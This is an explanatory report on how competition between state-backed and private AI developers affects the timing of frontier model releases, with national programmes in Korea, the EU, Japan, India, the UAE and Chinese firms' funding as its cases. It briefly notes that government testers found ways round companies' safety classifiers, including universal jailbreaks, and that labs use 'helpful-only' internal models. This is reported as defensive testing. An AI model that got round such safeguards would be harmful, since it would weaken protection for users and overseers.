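# State-backed and private AI developers: how their competition affects the pace of frontier model releases

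## What counts as a frontier release and who the developers are

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. They write software, solve scientific problems, hold conversations and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three companies are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Some governments pay for national models, and some supply developers with chips or buy shares in them. Developers compete for customers, staff and computing power, and many observers believe this competition makes new models arrive sooner.

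A model's release date is the first day people outside the developer can use it, whether through a service or by downloading it. Customers in a limited first round count as users, but evaluators who test the model before launch do not.

Deciding which models belong to the frontier is harder. The number of operations used to train a model is an unreliable test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December. The test therefore has to be capability, which outsiders can measure only in models they can access.

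Public rankings include only the models that companies have decided to sell, so they don't cover every frontier model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心 noticed that three points at the end of the charts belong to unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2.

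### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. After collecting and cleaning data, a developer *pretrains* a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. More chips can shorten pretraining, and a developer can skip it by building the next model on a base model it already has. Skipping it has become more attractive because, since the start of 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

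The second stage, *post-training*, turns the raw model into something useful. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They can therefore save time by automating the work, generating training data with other models, or accepting a lower specification.

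Developers also test their models internally. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies commonly set out when and how often to run such tests. A company in a hurry can start testing earlier, on unfinished versions of the model, or run fewer tests, and the executives responsible for revenue decide whether the results suffice.

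Next, the developer's own staff start to use the unreleased model, a stage called *internal deployment*. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a broader definition, which includes publicly available models used for sensitive work inside the company. That suits their concern with oversight, but the narrower definition is more useful for questions of timing. Internal versions can differ a good deal from public ones. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers or change production systems, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains.

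OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it to the public, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as further models that staff apparently used first. A company could in principle skip this period of internal use, but it has a reason to prolong it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). Sottiaux was praising his employer's product two days after its launch, so he may have overstated the six months, but the incentive is clear.

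Outside testing often comes late in the release process. Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A developer can shorten this step by handing over the model only a few days before launch. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because for many models the public record confirms that outside tests took place but doesn't give their length, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model's help and spot-checked by hand.

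A release may be *staged*, with selected users getting the model first and everyone else later. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported, and that counts as its release date even though most people had to wait. A staged release lets a developer put off some of the work that a general release requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists that work in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*: classifiers, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training in skills that the company's own researchers never needed from the model, such as slide design.

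Astra also shows how fast the last steps before a release can go. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was pausing internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, and that the work was still on hold on August 18. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The first customers had it on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause.

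### Who builds the models, and with whose money

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The list contains two kinds of company, and state-backed developers are a third kind of developer.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of *large corporations with their own data centres*. The parent's existing business, mostly advertising, pays for the chips, so they have steady funding that does not depend on the next model selling well. However, they do not get all of the parent's chips. Epoch AI points out that Google rents much of its compute to other firms or assigns it to other internal uses, so DeepMind has to share with Google's customers, including Anthropic. SpaceXAI also belongs in this group. Epoch AI's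 *AI Chip Owners* notes that its predecessor, xAI, was the only major stand-alone AI developer to own most of the compute it used. xAI then became part of SpaceX.

OpenAI and Anthropic are *startups that rent compute*, though neither is small any more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Both rely on investors and customers to pay for this compute and have to keep convincing them that their models are worth the money, which is one reason to expect a rival's release to put strong pressure on them. The distinction between this group and the first is becoming less clear, since Meta has signed deals to rent compute and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in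 2026, according to Epoch AI.

A *state-backed developer* depends materially on a government's money, ownership, chips or guaranteed orders. Classification therefore depends mostly on how much a developer relies on this support, which makes Chinese companies hard to classify. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The money comes from consumer apps, access to models and licensing, as well as work for businesses and government. Whether these firms also depend materially on the state has to be judged firm by firm.

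### What a government can offer

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) covers the programmes of nine governments and includes examples of most forms of state backing.

*Grants* are the simplest form of state support. India's national programme, IndiaAI, offers startup funds, educational grants and industrial subsidies because India has fewer established AI firms to buy from. Governments can provide *chips* through a public computing centre, such as Empire AI in Buffalo, which the state of New York helps to finance for researchers at partner universities. With *equity*, the state becomes an owner through an investment fund or a state-owned enterprise. Sitaraman and Parek put China in this category because its government keeps significant influence over many leading technology firms. With *guaranteed orders*, a government commits to buying access to models or computing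 time, which gives a developer predictable income.

Government access before release is a less clear fit for this list. When official testers examine a model early, the developer gets expert scrutiny it might not be able to buy, and perhaps some political goodwill, but the testers' findings can also delay the launch.

Private American developers have dealings of these kinds too. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract with a ceiling of $200 million, and in July it announced one of the same size for Google. Companies sometimes help the government in turn. OpenAI and Anthropic donated model access and development tools to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme for academic researchers. None of this makes the companies state-backed in the sense above. A $200 million ceiling is tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends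 on computing equipment each year, and OpenAI would survive losing the contract. Still, the difference between "state" and "private" developers is one of degree, and a government contract is weak evidence that a government sets a company's pace.

### Three claims about speed

People who say that competition "speeds up AI" may mean that it speeds up research, brings releases forward, or cuts testing. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

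Developers behave as if rivals could gain from their research knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition produces this secrecy, which presumably slows the field, since each company must rediscover what the others have hidden. To show that competition speeds research on balance, one would want a measure of progress that includes unreleased models, such as the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, and evidence that progress quickened when a rival drew close. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run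 while its rivals kept working, as Maundrill reported, which is evidence against a speeding effect. The next month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier.

For releases, the relevant measure is the time between the end of training and the first outside use. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck says companies now deploy models soon after they finish training and evaluating them, and attributes the change largely to competition. This is an informed insider's judgement and might well be right, but it rests on two old cases and a general impression,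 and cheaper or more automated testing would produce the same pattern.

Patel, by contrast, expects competition to speed up research but delay releases. Preparing a model for the public takes staff and compute away from building its successor, so a company racing towards much more powerful AI may decide not to release it. Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to calculate that from late February to late September 2026 the best internal model led the best public one by an average of about five points on a capability index. A wider gap in points would not necessarily mean longer delays, because faster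 research can widen the gap even if the delay before each release stays the same.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Buck makes an exception for a company that is confident of its lead and so has little to fear from waiting. Comparing release delays when the leader is far ahead with those when a rival is close behind would help settle the question, but this requires the dates on which training ended, which companies rarely publish.

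The greatest worry about competition is its effect on testing, which is also where the record is thinnest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the pace of development "can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management", but this doesn't show how often companies give in to that pressure. An early release is poor evidence that they have, since extra chips or a reused base model can save months without reducing testing. A late release doesn't prove care either, because the developer may have been using the model internally in the meantime. Better evidence would be the number of days evaluators had with the final version, the planned tests that nobody ran, and the flaws found after release that those tests would have caught.

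## What national AI programmes have built

Outside the United States and China, most state-backed AI projects build computing capacity, and only about a third produce models. The main public list of these projects is the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in April 2026 and updated in August. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says the index includes only projects with government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data.

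CNAS sorts the projects by layer. Infrastructure covers data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers or companies access to chips. Model projects train a new model or adapt an existing one, and data projects build national training datasets or platforms for sharing them. A project that spans two layers counts in both. CNAS dates each project by its announcement, so the index is better evidence of what governments have decided to do than of what they have finished. Spain's 1HealthAI, for instance, is listed with a budget of $97.1 million, but nobody has yet specified its chips. The spending totals have the same weakness, because they combine declared intentions with signed contracts and money already spent. By that measure, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment.

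The index grew by about a third between its two versions. The April figures below come from *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Chavez (2026), a co-author of the index. The August figures come from the index itself and from CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

| | April 2026 version (data to January) | August 2026 version (data to June) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 139 | 184 or 185 |
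| Coverage | 56 jurisdictions | 67 countries and the EU |
| Model projects | 50 | about 63 |
| Trained from scratch | 21 of the 40 that disclose a method | 21, or "about 40 percent" |
| Built on an existing open-weight model | 23 of the same 40 | 25 name their base |

Four projects in the April data did both, which is why 21 and 23 add up to more than 40. Somewhat more than half of the projects that disclosed a method in April had started from somebody else's model. The August figures are slightly inconsistent, because 21 out of 63 is a third, not 40%. Meta's Llama was the most common base model in both versions of the data, and fewer projects used Chinese models.

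In the August version, infrastructure makes up 59% of projects, models 32% and data 9%. Infrastructure's share of the new projects that governments launched rose from 62% in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026.

Most of the models that national programmes have trained from scratch are small, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. By comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

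### South Korea's contest

South Korea has tried harder than most countries to close that gap. In June 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition to train a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the ministry picked five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained.

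The first cut, in January 2026, removed the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry then drew criticism for changing its rules to admit a replacement, the startup Motif Technologies.

In the second cut, on August 18, the ministry eliminated Motif even though its model had the best benchmark result in the contest. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of a model's abilities. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced with models that scored 37, 35 and 31. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

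The scoring explains how this could happen. Benchmarks carried 40 of the 100 marks, expert reviews 35 and user tests 25. Only 25 of the 40 benchmark marks came from the Artificial Analysis index (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*); a Korean agency's tests supplied the rest. Motif filed an objection, complaining that the formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The lead shrank because the index counted for only a quarter of the total marks. Motif then lost more than four points on usability. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the test, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation.

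Dropping the team closest to the frontier is defensible if the aim is software that Korean offices will use, but odd if the aim is to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best model.

The state's material help has been modest. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Officials value six months' rental at roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. Leading developers pretrain on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. SK Telecom's earlier model, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters. According to CNAS, the company trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips that it had procured itself, with additional support from government grants. SK Telecom is therefore not a clear case of a developer that depends materially on the state.

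### The frontier programme

By the time of the second cut, ministers had begun to doubt the contest. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked in August whether a system designed a year and a half earlier could still be valid when AI was changing every three to six months. His deputy, Ryu Je-myung, said in October that global competition had entered a completely different phase since April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The companies in the contest told the ministry that they would need to pool resources instead of dividing them to compete at the frontier (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

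The result is a second programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. The September budget proposal assigns 3.85 trillion won to 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation and 800 billion won to training data, about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). The National Assembly passed the budget on December 2. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) gives the programme's total as 4.6 trillion won, and the difference looks like rounding.

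The government will take equity in the developer instead of paying grants, partly so that the public shares in any returns. Bae gave another reason at a parliamentary hearing in October, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry had first planned to give the work to the contest's two finalists. But that would have raised the state's supply from about 1,000 chips per company to 10,000 or more, and the ministry expected accusations of favouritism. So it opened the competition to everyone and switched to buying a stake. Private investors must match the public money. An opposition lawmaker at the same hearing put their share at 11 trillion won and worried that the ministry would pressure companies to pay it.

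Work should start in March 2027, eleven months after the Mythos preview and a month after the ministry expects to choose the contest's finalists. Much of the delay is procedural. The ministry would not invite bids until parliament had approved the money, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the investment.

Fear of losing access to foreign models added to the urgency. In July 2026, after Washington briefly restricted exports of several advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, Bae announced that Korea would train its own cybersecurity model within the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) presents the American restrictions as the reason for the rush. In September the ministry picked a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build the model. It had eliminated Naver Cloud from the national contest in January (The Korea Herald, *Naver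 Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). Bae has made the same argument for a frontier model, saying that Korea must not become subordinate to other nations.

The restrictions' contribution to the larger programme is less certain. The ministry had reportedly sent budget officials a draft on May 29 but has declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the draft already included the frontier programme. The Mythos preview may have been enough to prompt the programme without the restrictions.

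Ryu called competing with the American companies on equal terms unrealistic and named China's top open models as the target, in an interview with reporters transcribed in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). That target will also change. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, director of an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said that the original contest had also been meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

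### Japan, the European Union, India and the UAE

If Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China in August 2026, every Japanese, European, Indian and Emirati model on the Artificial Analysis index scored below 47. This gives an upper limit for the four programmes below, but not their individual scores.

Japan's GENIAC programme subsidises compute for domestic model developers, who must meet delivery milestones in return. In *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*, the consultant Nandlall groups Japan with Korea as countries that treat computing power as something to procure by a fixed date, and argues that this approach moves at the chip industry's pace, whereas grants are tied to annual budgets. Korea's frontier programme fits this argument poorly, since it has had to wait for both a budget vote and a bank.

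The European Union has the largest plans for compute. It wants four or five "gigafactories", each with roughly 100,000 advanced processors, ten times the Korean order. €20 billion of public money is meant to attract much more private investment. A call for interest drew 76 proposals from 16 member states, and a legal amendment in January 2026 allowed the EU to own a share of the computing time. The gigafactories are still only planned, and no frontier model has come out of them. Nandlall points out that European industry pays about twice the American price for electricity, which will make every training run there more expensive.

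India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its national mission subsidises shared compute from approved providers, and the government added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. Two publicly supported models, Sarvam and Param2, appeared at the AI summit in Delhi in February.

The UAE has spent heavily on compute in a cloud region run by a foreign company, Oracle. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Korea has budgeted about the same amount for 10,000 newer chips and a trillion tokens of data, so the Abu Dhabi budget presumably covers much besides hardware. A university and the technology group G42 built K2-Think, the UAE's flagship reasoning model of 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

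### Have these programmes hurried the leading labs?

There is no documented case of a leading lab bringing a release forward because of a national programme, but nobody seems to have looked for one systematically. CNAS tracks budgets, partners and announcements, which would not show a changed launch date at OpenAI or Google. So the remaining question is whether a national programme could plausibly lead to an earlier release.

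National programmes seem to put little direct competitive pressure on companies to release frontier models faster. A company has reason to hurry when a competitor is close enough to take its customers, but the best national model ranked tenth in August, and the official in charge of the most ambitious programme has said publicly that he is not trying to match the American companies.

National models add little to the existing pressure on prices, even though governments tend to give them away. Chavez found that 43 of the 50 model projects in the April data had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. A free model can take customers from a commercial one without being as good, but anyone content with a free model below the frontier can already download a Chinese one that is better than the national models.

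Governments could slow private labs a little by buying chips the labs want. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint in 2026, so every chip that goes to Seoul is one that a private developer cannot have. The effect of 10,000 chips must be tiny, but the European gigafactories, with up to half a million processors between them, might eventually be large enough to matter.

The influence of private developers on state programmes is much easier to document than the reverse. An American company previewed a model in April 2026, and by September the Korean government had rewritten its AI budget. Officials named the model as a reason. They were defending a very large budget request at the time, so their explanation calls for some caution, but it is consistent with the timing and with the change from many small grants to one large investment.

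State programmes can also set the pace of domestic releases. SK Telecom showed A.X K1 to the public at a ministry event in December 2025 and had to submit a successor for the evaluation that ended in August. The contest eliminates teams, so each has a deadline and a strong reason to meet it. However, the releases it speeds up are Korean models well short of the frontier.

The programmes have certainly brought business to private firms. According to CNAS, more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. In Korea's frontier programme, about four-fifths of the public money will go on chips.

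Most of these sales go to chipmakers, server manufacturers and cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic gain much less, because a government that wants control over its model usually starts from one it can download. National programmes may help the labs indirectly by paying for the next generation of chips that everybody uses. That would speed up the whole industry, and the effect couldn't be seen in any one company's release dates.

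Using suppliers' models has not given governments much influence over those suppliers. More national models are based on Meta's Llama than on any other model, yet Meta judged its newer model, Muse Spark, unsuitable for open release in its current form after internal safety reviews.

### Building or buying

The main argument for building a national model is that access to foreign ones can be cut off. A foreign company can change its terms or withdraw a service, and a foreign government can forbid the sale, as Korea saw in 2026. A country that trains its own model also keeps the people who know how to do it. Even critics of the Korean contest acknowledge that it enlarged the talent pool.

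A national model can be useful without being the best available. Switzerland trained its model Apertus from scratch, and it performs below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Officials who may not send documents abroad cannot use a more capable model hosted there.

National models are expensive to build and soon become outdated. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to use whichever model is most capable, which would leave the original national model with few users if the frontier programme succeeds. By the same reasoning, the frontier programme's own model would have few users if it were less capable than those foreign companies sell.

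A government that trains its own model on Nvidia's chips still depends on an American supplier, though a different one. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. Having the chips still helps, because those already in a Korean data centre keep running after an export ban, while access to a model on an American server can end the same day. But chips wear out and become outdated, and replacements also need an export licence.

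Nandlall considers it rational for a small country to buy a cloud region from a large provider. The country gets better models at once, and a contract can require that data stay in the country under local law. But the provider keeps most of the profit and decides what to offer next. CNAS wants Washington to make such purchases more attractive by promising predictable access to American technology. CNAS is an American think tank concerned with American influence, but its advice identifies the main weakness of buying, which is that the buyer has to trust that promise.

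Adapting an open-weight model avoids much of the dilemma. It costs a fraction of training from scratch, and nobody else can switch off a copy on a government's own machines. This weakens the case for Korea's frontier programme more than its defenders admit. If the programme succeeds on Ryu's terms, Korea will have a model about as good as China's best open ones, which it could have downloaded instead. The 4.7 trillion won is therefore insurance in case Korea cannot trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, or developers stop releasing good open models. Both are plausible. Chavez notes that Alibaba has signalled it may follow Meta in keeping more of its models closed, and a country that waits until that happens to start its own programme will need years to catch up.

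Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should keep its own development of public chatbots to a minimum and buy commercial Korean AI services instead, so that startups can show other clients a record of sales. The government already does some of this through its "AI for everyone" scheme, which has 250 billion won for 2027, about a twentieth of the frontier budget, to give the public access to chatbots and agents that run on Korean models. Officials estimate that the money will cover renting about 2,000 B200 chips, enough for ten million users a day. Government orders like these give developers income that does not depend on matching the latest American release, so they may well reduce the pressure to release models quickly.

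## Chinese developers, state money and open-weight models

Private investors own and fund most of China's leading open-weight developers. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. State investors put far more money into some of these companies in 2026 than before, but remain minority shareholders.

### DeepSeek's shareholders

DeepSeek refused outside capital for years and relied on founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. It accepted outside investment in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The first outside round closed in June and raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang invested 20 billion himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund,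 invested 1 billion, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资，AI赛道再添重磅催化* (2026).

Public records support the last figure. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July that the state fund holds about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to the company registry. A stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which had bought a small stake through a different fund, implies that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, the state fund's stake is worth about 0.98 billion yuan.

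DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), with state investors supplying 27%, up from 2% in the first. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in Chinese by 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The national fund added another 1 billion, and the state-owned companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life also invested. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that China Mobile and a Citic Securities entity ranked just behind Tencent and CATL in November registry records.

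State investors have supplied about 19% of the money DeepSeek raised, but they own a much smaller share of the company. All the second-round investors listed in the registry together hold 17.3%. If state investors own 27% of that stake, they hold roughly 5% of DeepSeek, including the national fund's first purchase.

They also have few votes. Most first-round investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controls, give up their voting rights and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Only the national fund was exempt. The exemption may have political meaning, but a 0.28% stake carries very little voting power. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the round to keep control.

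DeepSeek probably didn't need the state's money. *虚构的百亿份额* (邹 and 刘, 2026) describes investors who spent months chasing a share of the second funding round while middlemen offered them allocations that did not exist. A company with that much demand for its shares doesn't depend materially on any one group of shareholders.

State money helps to buy chips. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled the round partly for this reason. State investors have thus probably helped it develop models faster, but there is no sign that they choose its release dates.

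### Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

State-backed investors took stakes in Moonshot in the spring. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, listed a Beijing city fund and a fund under the Shanghai Guosheng Group, and Yicai Global (2026) also named China Mobile. A social security fund vehicle followed in July, according to 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026).

The national AI fund's stake in Moonshot is less certain than its stake in DeepSeek. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of state funds' investments, names the fund as the lead investor in the $3.5 billion round that Moonshot closed in July. Lena Park, writing in Forkast, calls it the anchor investor. But the fund has never published a list of its investments, and neither account is as reliable as a registry entry. Park also wrote that the fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first round, but it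 ended up supplying 2% of the money.

Moonshot had plenty of private offers, whatever the fund contributed. The delivery company Meituan led its previous round, which valued it at $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). Investors in the July round offered more than three times the target, and Moonshot closed it early, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi完成35亿美元F轮融资 Pre IPO轮已提前开启*. Moonshot can also use a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips that belongs to Alibaba, a private company, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026). That is about twenty times as many chips as the Korean government gives each team in its contest.

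Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses. The state's known holding is small. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a government internet fund had taken a 1% stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries. Such "golden shares" can carry special rights over a business, but this one concerns media, and Alibaba would have the money to build models without it.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has the longest record of state support. It grew out of the public Tsinghua University, and in March 2025 it raised 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) from investors tied to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It has since listed in Hong Kong. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes a cluster in Beijing where companies have investors, staff and official support nearby. Z.ai may well have been state-backed in its early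 years, but that description is harder to defend now that it can sell shares to the public.

The national fund doesn't seem to have chosen one company to favor. Its publicly known commitments come to less than a tenth of its 60 billion yuan. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund put 1.4 billion yuan into Kling, Kuaishou's video-generation business. That is more than it put into either DeepSeek round.

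### Why they publish their weights

Open weights help Chinese companies win customers abroad. A foreign firm that will not send its data to China can run the model on its own machines or rent it from a local cloud provider. In February 2026 Moonshot began earning more abroad than in China, and after it launched Kimi K3 in July, over 70% of the people who signed up lived outside China, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. Moonshot had been losing users in China. Kimi's monthly audience fell by 55%, to about 9 million, by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained users.

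Developers can publish a model's weights and still earn some income from it. K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to Sacra, Reuters reported in August that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's revenue from K3.

A widely used model also attracts investors. Moonshot had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion but raised $3.5 billion after K3 appeared, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Moonshot and DeepSeek are both reportedly preparing to go public (Gordon, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, 2026), which gives each a reason to show something impressive before the other does. This looks much like the pressure on American startups. Commercial motives are enough to explain why these companies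 publish open models, though Beijing may welcome the influence the models bring.

Those motives can change. Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

### How many months behind

*Capability lag* is the usual measure of the distance between these models and the American frontier. It compares open-weight and closed models by a single score that combines their results on the same tests. The lag on a given date is the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model available on that date.

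Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, and scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure. OpenAI's GPT-5 had come close in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro exceeded K2.6's score on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind the frontier.

In the same data, the best closed model available that April day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about six points higher. The gaps in points and in months can move in different directions, because a fixed number of points takes less time to cover when the whole field is advancing quickly.

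The estimated lag is imprecise. K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the low end would put K2.6 below GPT-5 and make the lag more than eight months, while a score at the high end would put it ahead of every closed model then on sale. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, which would make the true uncertainty smaller, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means little.

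Four estimates cover the period from late 2025 to the end of 2026. Three are from Epoch AI, and the fourth is from Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, who used scores from Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capabilities, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capabilities, average since January | 4 months |
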